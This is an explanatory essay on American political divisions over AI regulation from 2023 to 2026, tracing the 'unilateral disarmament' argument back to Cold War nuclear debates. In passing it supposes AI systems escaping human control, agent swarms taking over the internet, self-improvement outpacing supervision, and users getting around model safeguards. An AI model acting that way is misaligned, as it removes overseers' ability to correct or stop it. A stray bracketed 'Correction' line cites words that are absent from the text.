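# Left, right and the AI race: political positions on AI regulation and the conservative case against slowing down alone

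## What is being argued about, and what "unilateral disarmament" means

American politicians disagree, even within each party, about how strictly the government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and whether anyone should slow its development. Republicans range from investors who want almost no rules to populists who distrust the companies building the technology. Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 but still face President Trump's veto, range from senators who want an immediate halt to senators who want a joint halt with China. Most of the debate involves the worry that China may end up with the stronger AI if the United States slows down and China does not.

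Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, voiced that worry on September 13, 2026. The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay proposing that developers slow down. Phifer reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slowing. Johnson was facing calls to cancel the House recess and pass a law, but he refused. He told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (evidently meaning "overtake"), as Murphy reports in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026).

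Johnson said it was fine if the companies wanted to slow down. Two days later he repeated that they could regulate themselves, but he also asked for independent auditors and more transparency, and he expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

If slower American development hands China the lead, it does so whether Congress orders the slowdown or the companies choose it. Johnson could reply that a company can speed up again immediately, while a law stays in force until Congress repeals it. He also told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to know the details. Both points are reasonable, but they are objections to Congress ordering a slowdown, and they would hold even if China had no AI industry.

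### Three separate questions

Johnson's remarks touch on three questions that people tend to argue about together. One is what requirements AI products should meet, such as outside audits or an off switch. Another is whether Washington or the states should set those requirements. The last is how fast companies should build the most capable systems. You can't reliably infer a person's view on one question from their view on another.

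Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, is willing to restrict what AI products can do but does not want to lose time to China. He has said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Phillips notes in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (2026) that Cruz is also working on a bipartisan bill that he says would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI.

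Amy Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee and chairs Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against new data centres. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (Womack, 2026) quotes her insisting that Washington should not strip states and towns of their authority over these projects. But her group opposes blanket moratoriums on data centres, and she also wants to make sure that China does not win the AI race.

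David Sacks, the White House's former AI "czar", shows the reverse combination. He favors light regulation but does not appear to object to a slower pace. In September he said the major labs should pace development on their own, without the government stepping in.

In the debate over who should regulate AI, preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. Trump has pushed for it, and Elkind (2026), of Fox News, writes that Trump issued a moratorium in late 2025 on states' ability to enact their own AI regulations. Preemption could make regulation stricter or looser, because Congress could replace state rules with a demanding national standard or with very little.

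### Models, chips and moratoriums

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Models soon lose that status as newer ones overtake them. Only a few companies build frontier models. Proposals to slow AI down usually target the next frontier model, not the chatbots people already use.

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Governments that want to change the pace of AI tend to target compute because advanced chips are physical, expensive and countable, while ideas cross borders easily and software costs almost nothing to copy.

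Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, here chiefly to China. They are meant to slow the rival, so a person can consistently support them and oppose any slowdown at home. Others support both. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called in December 2026 for an immediate pause on advanced model development and data centre construction, and for a pause on chip sales to China, according to Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*.

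People in this debate use "moratorium" to mean different things. Johnson rejected a moratorium on developing AI, Kremer's group opposes one on building data centres, and Trump's applied to state laws. A pause on development, in the strict sense, halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A slowdown is milder, because companies keep developing frontier models but deliberately do so more slowly. Amodei's September essay asked for a slowdown and said that "progress will still seem fast."

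### The nuclear origin of the phrase

Opponents of an American slowdown often call it "unilateral disarmament", which literally means giving up weapons without an equivalent concession from a rival. The phrase became politically charged during the Cold War, especially in Britain, where the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament argued from the late 1950s that the country should give up its nuclear weapons on its own.

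The Labour Party took up much of this position in its manifesto for the 1983 election. Labour promised to cancel Trident, the planned submarine missile system. It would refuse to host American cruise missiles, remove any that had already arrived, and carry through a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament. It also promised to stay in NATO and to include Polaris, Britain's existing missile force, in disarmament negotiations, saying that unilateralism and multilateralism "must go hand in hand".

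The Conservatives thought this absurd. In a confidential briefing, *Labour Manifesto 1983* (1983), the Conservative Research Department summed up the policy as "unilateral nuclear disarmament" and warned of a state "rendering itself defenceless in the face of its enemies". In another election document, the department (1983) reprinted Labour's "hand in hand" line under the heading "Having their cake". The label was mostly fair. Labour did offer to bargain over Polaris, but it had little to bargain with because it had already promised to be non-nuclear within five years.

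[Correction: the words "I-beam rhetoric aside" in the sentence above are a slip and should be deleted.]

Labour lost that election and the next. In May 1989 its national executive voted 17 to 8 to keep the missiles as bargaining chips, dropping what NZPA-Reuter's *Unilateralism goes in Labour policy review* called a "vote-losing policy". The policy may not have lost the votes. openDemocracy's *Pro nuclear propaganda in 1983* calls that belief mistaken and argues that Conservative spin doctors exploited the word "unilateral". The 1983 manifesto also included withdrawal from the European Economic Community and massive public investment, as the BBC's *1983 Labour manifesto* recalls, so the election was not a vote on missiles alone, but politicians still learned to fear the word.

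The American campaign of the same years instead asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This proposal, which became known as the nuclear freeze, came from Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher. In 1979 she urged peace activists to make their proposed unilateral moratorium on nuclear weapons bilateral, arguing that most Americans would then agree with them, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She explained in TIME's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

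In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution for a nuclear freeze. The resolution, reprinted in full in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" and then to negotiate reductions. It did not call for the United States to stop first. Even in December 1983, when campaigners sought to cut off money for weapons tests, they made the cut conditional on the Soviet Union halting the same activities.

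President Reagan's main objection was that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", so a freeze on both sides would lock in an American disadvantage. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) added that a freeze would be very hard, if not impossible, to verify, and that Moscow would have no reason to trade away its advantage afterwards. These are serious arguments against a mutual freeze, whether or not the missile counts behind them were right.

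Other critics treated the campaign as one-sided. The Heritage Foundation argued that the moral case against deterrence, which some pro-freeze clergy made, ultimately led to unilateral nuclear disarmament, though it conceded in a note that most freeze supporters did not necessarily want that. The preacher Jerry Falwell took out newspaper advertisements against "unilateral disarmers". Reagan suggested that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the movement. In a March 1983 speech, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, he called a freeze "a very dangerous fraud".

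Even so, 74 percent of respondents in an April 1982 poll supported a bilateral, verifiable nuclear freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 that August, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, with so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to set Kennedy's version aside.

### Unilateral and mutual slowdown

The same distinction applies to AI. In a unilateral slowdown, the United States or its companies slow down alone, whatever China does. A mutual slowdown binds both countries and gives each a way to check that the other is complying, which arms-control specialists call verification. Johnson's warning that China will pull ahead is an argument against a unilateral slowdown. A critic of a mutual slowdown has to argue instead that China would refuse, that it would cheat without being noticed, or that slowing down is a mistake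 even if everyone does it.

Supporters of a pause complain that their opponents skip this step. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker keeps proposing a bilateral pause and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral one. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the first speaker protests. The speaker cites the activist group PauseAI, which asks for an international treaty that China signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind.

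That defence fits some politicians in 2026. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September to seek common testing rules with Xi and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Amodei supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, as Betz reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

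Some proposals appear to call for a pause without waiting for an international agreement. Slotkin wants an immediate pause, which on its face would start before any treaty exists. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed pausing development until Congress creates an oversight agency, a condition Washington can meet alone. Critics therefore have some basis for calling such proposals unilateral, although Slotkin's halt on chip sales would put at least some pressure on China's pace too.

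The nuclear comparison is also misleading in places. Reagan opposed a freeze because he thought his country was behind, whereas Trump says of AI, "We're leading China." If he is right, a mutual halt would preserve an American lead, and Beijing should be the reluctant side. The Soviet Union rejected a partial freeze in 1964, saying it would lock in Soviet inferiority. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue argues instead that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing. Which view is right probably depends on whether Chinese leaders expect to close the gap, since a pause would take away their chance to catch up but also keep them from falling further behind.

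"Disarmament" is also a strong word for a slowdown. Labour proposed to give up missiles that Britain already had, whereas a company that pauses training keeps every model it has built. Many people who want to slow AI fear loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Making a country's warheads more capable does not create that danger. The arms-race comparison fits much better if the danger is small, because if it is large, a country racing ahead endangers itself as well as its rival.

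### Five camps

National-security hawks, who sit in both parties, judge AI policy first by its effect on the rivalry with China. The tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials, favours fast development and few rules. The populist right distrusts large technology companies and puts workers, families and faith first. On the left, Sanders and his allies want to halt development and bring the industry under public control. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Sanders's September bill would permanently ban "superintelligence" and create a federal AI department. A fifth camp, with members in both parties, wants both safety rules at home and limits on China's access to advanced chips.

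These camps overlap. That same month, Sanders spoke at a conference calling for a more human approach to AI, as did Stephen Bannon, a Trump ally and leading voice of the populist right.

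## How AI regulation became a party question, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, a politician's party was a poor predictor of their view of AI. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, replied that unless China showed evidence of pausing too, "we would be restricting our ability to move forward" while China kept going, according to Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development*.

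Rounds estimated that a pause would lose six months to a year, and he doubted that anyone could enforce one on rival countries. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, thought that "unscrupulous actors" and foreign adversaries would carry on regardless. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wanted the industry to be cautious. So did JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, who told Fox News that if Musk and Wozniak were urging caution, he was "inclined to agree with them."

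A Senate Armed Services subcommittee, chaired by the Democrat Joe Manchin, heard Rounds's argument again in April 2023. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, told the senators that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker. Shyam Sankar, of the defence software company Palantir, warned that China required its models to "display socialist characteristics" and that such models could become the world's standard. But Matheny also wanted the government to license new models and restrict exports of AI technology, and Fox News reported that both senators and witnesses preferred regulation to a pause.

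The mood lasted through the autumn. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, ran a series of closed-door forums on AI with Rounds and two other senators, a Democrat and a Republican. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing body for advanced models. None of this produced a comprehensive law, and the president took the first big federal step without Congress.

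### Biden's order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. This rule was compulsory, although Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes Biden's approach as voluntary. That description does fit the safety pledges he had collected from companies a few months earlier. The order also told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as hiring and housing.

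President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made AI rules much easier to identify with one party. No Republican in Congress had voted for it, since executive orders don't go through Congress, and it combined civil-rights policy with reporting rules for frontier models. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

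Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reprints. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

At a summit in Paris that February, Vance, now vice president, said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and advised governments to be suspicious when large incumbents asked for safety rules. Two years earlier he had deferred to the industry's own warnings. Partisanship may explain the change, but so may events in between. GPT-4's successors had not caused a catastrophe, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, which made Rounds's worry look more urgent.

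### The 99 to 1 vote and the fight over state laws

Republicans then split over whether Congress should block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz led the push for a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban, but then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the provision.

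On July 1 the Senate struck the preemption provision by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Senators were less united than the tally suggests, because Cruz and others voted with Blackburn after the deal had collapsed. Still, the tech right had asked a Republican Congress for preemption and lost, mainly because conservatives who distrust the technology companies would not support it. The division over who should regulate AI was within the Republican party rather than between the parties.

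Trump continued without Congress, releasing America's AI Action Plan later that month. The plan called for "examining and removing onerous regulations", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He also barred federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in an order whose title referred to preventing "woke AI". Although the plan favored deregulation, it also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national-security risks.

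In December 2025 Trump returned to the issue of state AI laws. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that 50 different sets of rules burden start-ups especially and that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He also objected to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models "to produce false results".

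This order did not cancel any state law, so Fox News's later description of it as a moratorium is too strong. The order set up a task force of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband funds from the states that had passed them. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look at ways to override state rules on disclosure and on what models may output. Preempting most state laws would still require an act of Congress, so he told his staff to draft a bill.

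That draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. Those exceptions were probably a concession to the Republicans who had defeated the ban in July. When Trump unveiled a legislative framework in March 2026, the first priorities in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) were again protecting children, strengthening communities and supporting creators.

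### The turn after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it judged too dangerous for public release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The administration, which had spent fifteen months removing AI rules, now had to decide whether a private company should control such a tool alone.

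Trump at first backed away from a draft order on AI safety that Mythos had helped to inspire, Cameron reports. The version he signed on June 2 set 30 days of early government access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than headlines about AI oversight suggested. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of systems' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select with officials. Under a separate clause, the order does not authorise any mandatory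 licensing or preclearance of new models.

So the administration had changed its position, but its concern was hacking rather than loss of control. It had also explicitly rejected the licences that Matheny had recommended to a receptive Senate subcommittee three years earlier.

Within two weeks, the government cast doubt on the word "voluntary" by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban lasted a couple of weeks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that the White House had to use export-control law because no AI-specific safety law existed. Washington usually uses export controls against China.

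This time the complaint came from the free-market right. According to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, said that the government's vetting of models was clearly "not voluntary at all". He thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", and he worried about any president's power to punish "politically unfavored actors". It is hard to tell from outside whether officials were retaliating or responding to a real flaw. But Trump's government had now pulled a frontier model from the market, which Biden's had never done, and it had not needed a new statute to do so.

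In July the White House reportedly went further. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that officials were dictating which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the companies had chosen these organisations themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said participation was voluntary. But the June order gives officials a part in choosing the partners, so dictating the choice would be a plausible extension of it.

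In August, officials also finished a framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News found that they still had not published it on September 10. The secrecy made it hard for anyone in either party to say what federal policy was. Abroad, the administration kept to its older message. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that it pressed other governments at a G20 ministers' meeting in early September not to create new AI regulators, while its own staff were debating one modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body.

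### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed and said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave, told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

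Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter and now ran his own AI lab, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by lunchtime, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

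A company could carry out only part of Amodei's plan alone. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, including badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Limits on the pace of development would need coordination among the labs, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. As a further step, Amodei hoped for agreements with rivals such as China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest of these would ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons, and the hardest would limit how fast AI systems could build better versions of themselves.

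Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have", and that slowing by more than that lead would let projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. Rounds had started from the same concern about China in 2023, but he treated any delay as a loss, whereas Amodei treated the lead as time the country could use to work on safety.

Trump rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He called the companies' fears "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. On social media, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

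David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, made a more careful case. He suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that newer rivals will struggle to meet. He pointed out that labs already have a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the public would know that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

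The two replies do not fit together well. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thought they wanted regulation because it would protect them. Sacks's version is more plausible, and the liability point is good. But his dare does not answer Coxon, whose complaint was about competition. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, and liability for a future cyberattack won't necessarily outweigh that. Altman partly took up the dare. He said his company did not need to wait for legislation, and on September 29 he told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

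Sacks's remark about the election sharpened the party division by casting a slowdown as a Democratic cause, weeks before the midterms and with Bernie Sanders already proposing a forced pause. But the dispute also blurred that division, because the people Sacks was answering included Musk, one of Trump's biggest donors in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, while the president was telling the public that none were needed.

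### The accord of September 29

Trump's eventual policy was to let the companies regulate themselves. On September 29 he and Mike Johnson met technology executives at the White House, where Trump signed a one-page accord with Musk, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' findings. Johnson called the commitments voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" and expected the companies to end up "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

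These measures concern oversight, not the pace of development. NPR notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Supporters of binding rules could cite that line, but it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

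Each side could therefore claim the accord. Amodei, described as a "MAGA bogeyman" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), signed it and said it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as the end of the matter and credited Trump's leadership. The same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The new name changed no rules, but it gave his supporters a prouder term for a technology that worried many voters.

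### The October task force and its factions

In early October Trump put the administration's scattered AI work under one task force, with 120 days to recommend a policy. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, runs the federal personnel office and used to be a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became AI czar. Trump's team had also considered Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the post, according to *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* (Gold and Talcott, 2026).

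The members disagreed from the start. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight. They favoured the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews, which had already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, were wary of both a slowdown and new regulation, partly because they feared either would reduce competition among frontier companies.

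Kupor himself argued that rules written for "a static set of knowledge" would have unintended consequences as the technology moved on. He and other officials also believed that audits reported to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law and could do much of what a regulator does. That hope is reasonable for dangers that affect a company's share price, but weaker for harms that fall mostly on people who own no shares.

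The administration had other disputes over AI besides the one between Bessent and Sacks. Commerce and the White House technology office were reportedly competing for control of AI policy, although a White House spokesperson called the report "fake news". Bessent also quarrelled with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chips. According to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), Bessent wanted tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's products. That puts the treasury secretary close to the cross-party camp that wants domestic safety checks and strict export controls, and some distance from the tech right in his own administration.

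The balance shifted again after the midterms, when Trump announced on November 6 that he was moving Wiles to another role, as Phillips reports in *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role* (2026). For eight months she had been the official coordinating the departments' work on AI, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that followed. Supporters of oversight had lost their best-placed ally before the task force's deadline, around the start of February 2027.

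### Where the partisan framing came from

Republican leaders clearly tied AI rules to Biden, both in the 2024 platform and in Trump's order of December 2025, where he accused Biden of trying "to paralyze this industry". Those documents can't establish that Biden's name changed anyone's mind. Trump's June order offers a rough test. Like Biden's policy, it was meant to give the government an early look at frontier models, but the administration presented it as a break with Biden's "bureaucratic constraints". Republicans may have disliked Biden more than the policy, or they may have cared about the real differences, since Trump's scheme was voluntary on paper and covered only cyber risks. Both explanations are probably partly true.

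The link with "woke AI" is also well documented, in the 2024 platform, the July 2025 order and the complaint about Colorado. Conservatives had a real grievance after Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers in February 2024, for which the company apologised. But a law about biased hiring software has little to do with how fast a lab trains its next model. It is a reasonable guess that anger about the first spread to the second because both are called "AI regulation".

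Distrust of safety nonprofits is well documented among a few influential people. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices. Anthropic later hired several of Biden's AI officials. Sacks was accusing the company of regulatory capture by October 2025, almost a year before Amodei's essay, so the suspicion of the essay had a history. There is much less reason to think that ordinary Republican voters know or care who funds these groups.

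Technology donors moved right. In July 2024 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump and named AI policy among their reasons, and Musk spent heavily on his campaign. People from the technology industry, including Sacks and Kupor, then took government jobs. This is good evidence that the donors had access, but they did not always get what they wanted. Preemption, a leading request of the tech right, got one vote in the Senate. The donors also disagree with each other, as Musk's support for Amodei showed.

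The claim that voters took their cues from leaders has the weakest direct support, though the general effect is real. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that students judged a welfare proposal largely by which party they were told had backed it, even when its content conflicted with their own ideology. People may well treat an unfamiliar subject like AI the same way. Data centres are harder for the theory to explain. Trump has championed them, yet at the end of September NPR still described local opposition as bipartisan. His cue was mixed, since his administration also calls data centres a "community decision". But people living near a proposed site can form a view of it without a politician's help, which is harder to do with a frontier model that only a few organisations are allowed to use.

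## The national-security case against slowing down alone

Mike Rounds warned against a one-sided pause in March 2023, when the parties had barely begun to divide over AI, so party loyalty can't be the whole reason that conservatives make this argument. National-security hawks have since turned it into the standard objection to an American slowdown. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
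2. China will not stop if the United States does.
3. A country that loses the lead will find it hard to regain.
4. A world led by the Chinese Communist Party's AI would be worse than a world led by America's.
5. So the United States must not slow down alone.

Most hawks defend one or two of the premises and assume the rest. The conclusion also requires that building frontier models at full speed be less dangerous than coming second, an assumption few of them state.

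### AI and national power

Trump put the first premise most briefly: "Whoever wins AI, wins." Phillips reports that in September 2026 Trump also worried aloud that a country that failed to win would be "in a very bad position".

Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, argues in *Trump sees the China threat* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that AI will help determine who leads the world economy and who sets the technical standards that other countries follow. He thinks America starts well ahead, with about $194 billion of venture capital going to its AI companies in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total. Babin repeats Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes", but his own proposals are modest and don't conflict with a mutual slowdown. His bill would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data for AI training, and his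 committee has approved ten AI bills on matters such as researchers' access to computing.

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, adds that the losers of the AI race come to depend on foreign technology, which leaves them open to coercion.

*China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* (Washington Examiner) argues that AI speeds up scouting and targeting, so the armed forces that use it best may gain a decisive advantage. Arthur Herman wrote in 2024 for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that Chinese engineers had reportedly used AI to design a warship's electrical layout in about a day, a job that would have taken a human team almost a year.

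In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (Washington Examiner, 2025), J. Michael Waller of the Center for Security Policy, a hawkish research group, imagines Chinese agents launching drones from a Missouri RV park to destroy the B-2 bombers at a nearby air base. Ukraine had recently hit Russian bombers with drones hidden in trucks, so the scenario is plausible. But Waller also says China is already far ahead in making and deploying drones. If so, slowing work on the next frontier model would change little, because that lead comes largely from factories.

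Hacking is better evidence because the capability comes directly from the model. It is central to Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, which specialises in nuclear deterrence. They point out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. They add that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign. The group attacked about thirty targets and got into roughly four. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their paper containing these examples.

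### What China would do

Herman dates China's AI ambition to May 2017, when AlphaGo, a Google program, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game go. Within two months Beijing published a plan to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. Herman stresses that the Chinese pressed on with the plan while Americans, including some of the technology's pioneers, called for a moratorium on research. *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* (Washington Examiner) argues that human-level AI is now central to Xi's strategy.

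This is good evidence that China wants to lead, but weaker evidence of how its leaders would respond to an American slowdown, because the United States did not slow down in 2023 and their response was never tested. Still, the premise needs little historical support, because a government that is behind has an obvious reason to use the time when its rival stops, unless its leaders themselves fear losing control of the technology.

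Babin and Herman disagree about how formidable China is. Herman fears China because its AI effort is centralised and serves one agenda, while Babin says America's greatest strength has never been central planning. If Babin is right that free enterprise is better at developing AI, Americans have less reason to think a modest delay would let China take the lead.

### Whether a lost lead comes back

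Marc Thiessen, a conservative columnist, argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026) that falling behind in AI would be far worse than falling behind in nuclear weapons. He relies on Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building more. AI is different, in Brose's view, because each generation of models helps to build the next, so the country with the better models improves faster and its lead keeps growing. A country that falls behind may find it "impossible" to ever catch up.

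Brose sells the products that an arms race would require, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it. A more serious problem is that followers have been catching up at low cost, so a lead doesn't look permanent. Dodge and Hochberg note that the model China's DeepSeek released in January 2025 reportedly cost under $6 million to train. They think the company almost certainly trained it on the outputs of stronger Western models, a technique called distillation.

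Brose could answer that this will change once AI does most of the work of improving AI. He may be right, but the third premise is then a forecast. A model that improves itself too fast for China to follow might also improve too fast for its developers to supervise. Brose wants developers to take every possible care, but he insists that "we cannot slow down". Anyone who expects AI to improve that fast needs to explain how developers could still take that care.

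### American and Chinese robots

Ted Cruz's joke that he prefers American killer robots to Chinese ones contains a real argument. He assumes that someone will build the robots, so the only question is who will control them. In March 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, said that if the Chinese win the race "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*).

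Herman supports this premise best, because he describes what the Chinese government already does with AI. China had more than 500 million surveillance cameras by 2021, over half of the world's total. In Xinjiang, the home region of the Uighur minority, police use an app that can flag people for spending time abroad or using a lot of electricity. Judges across the country must explain in writing why they depart from an AI system's recommendation. Herman thinks the Communist Party wants to remake the rest of the world along these lines.

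Some also argue from history that the winner of the AI race would spread its politics. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* summarises the argument that Chinese AI might spread surveillance and control of information, as Britain's steam engines and looms spread British law, language and institutions around the world.

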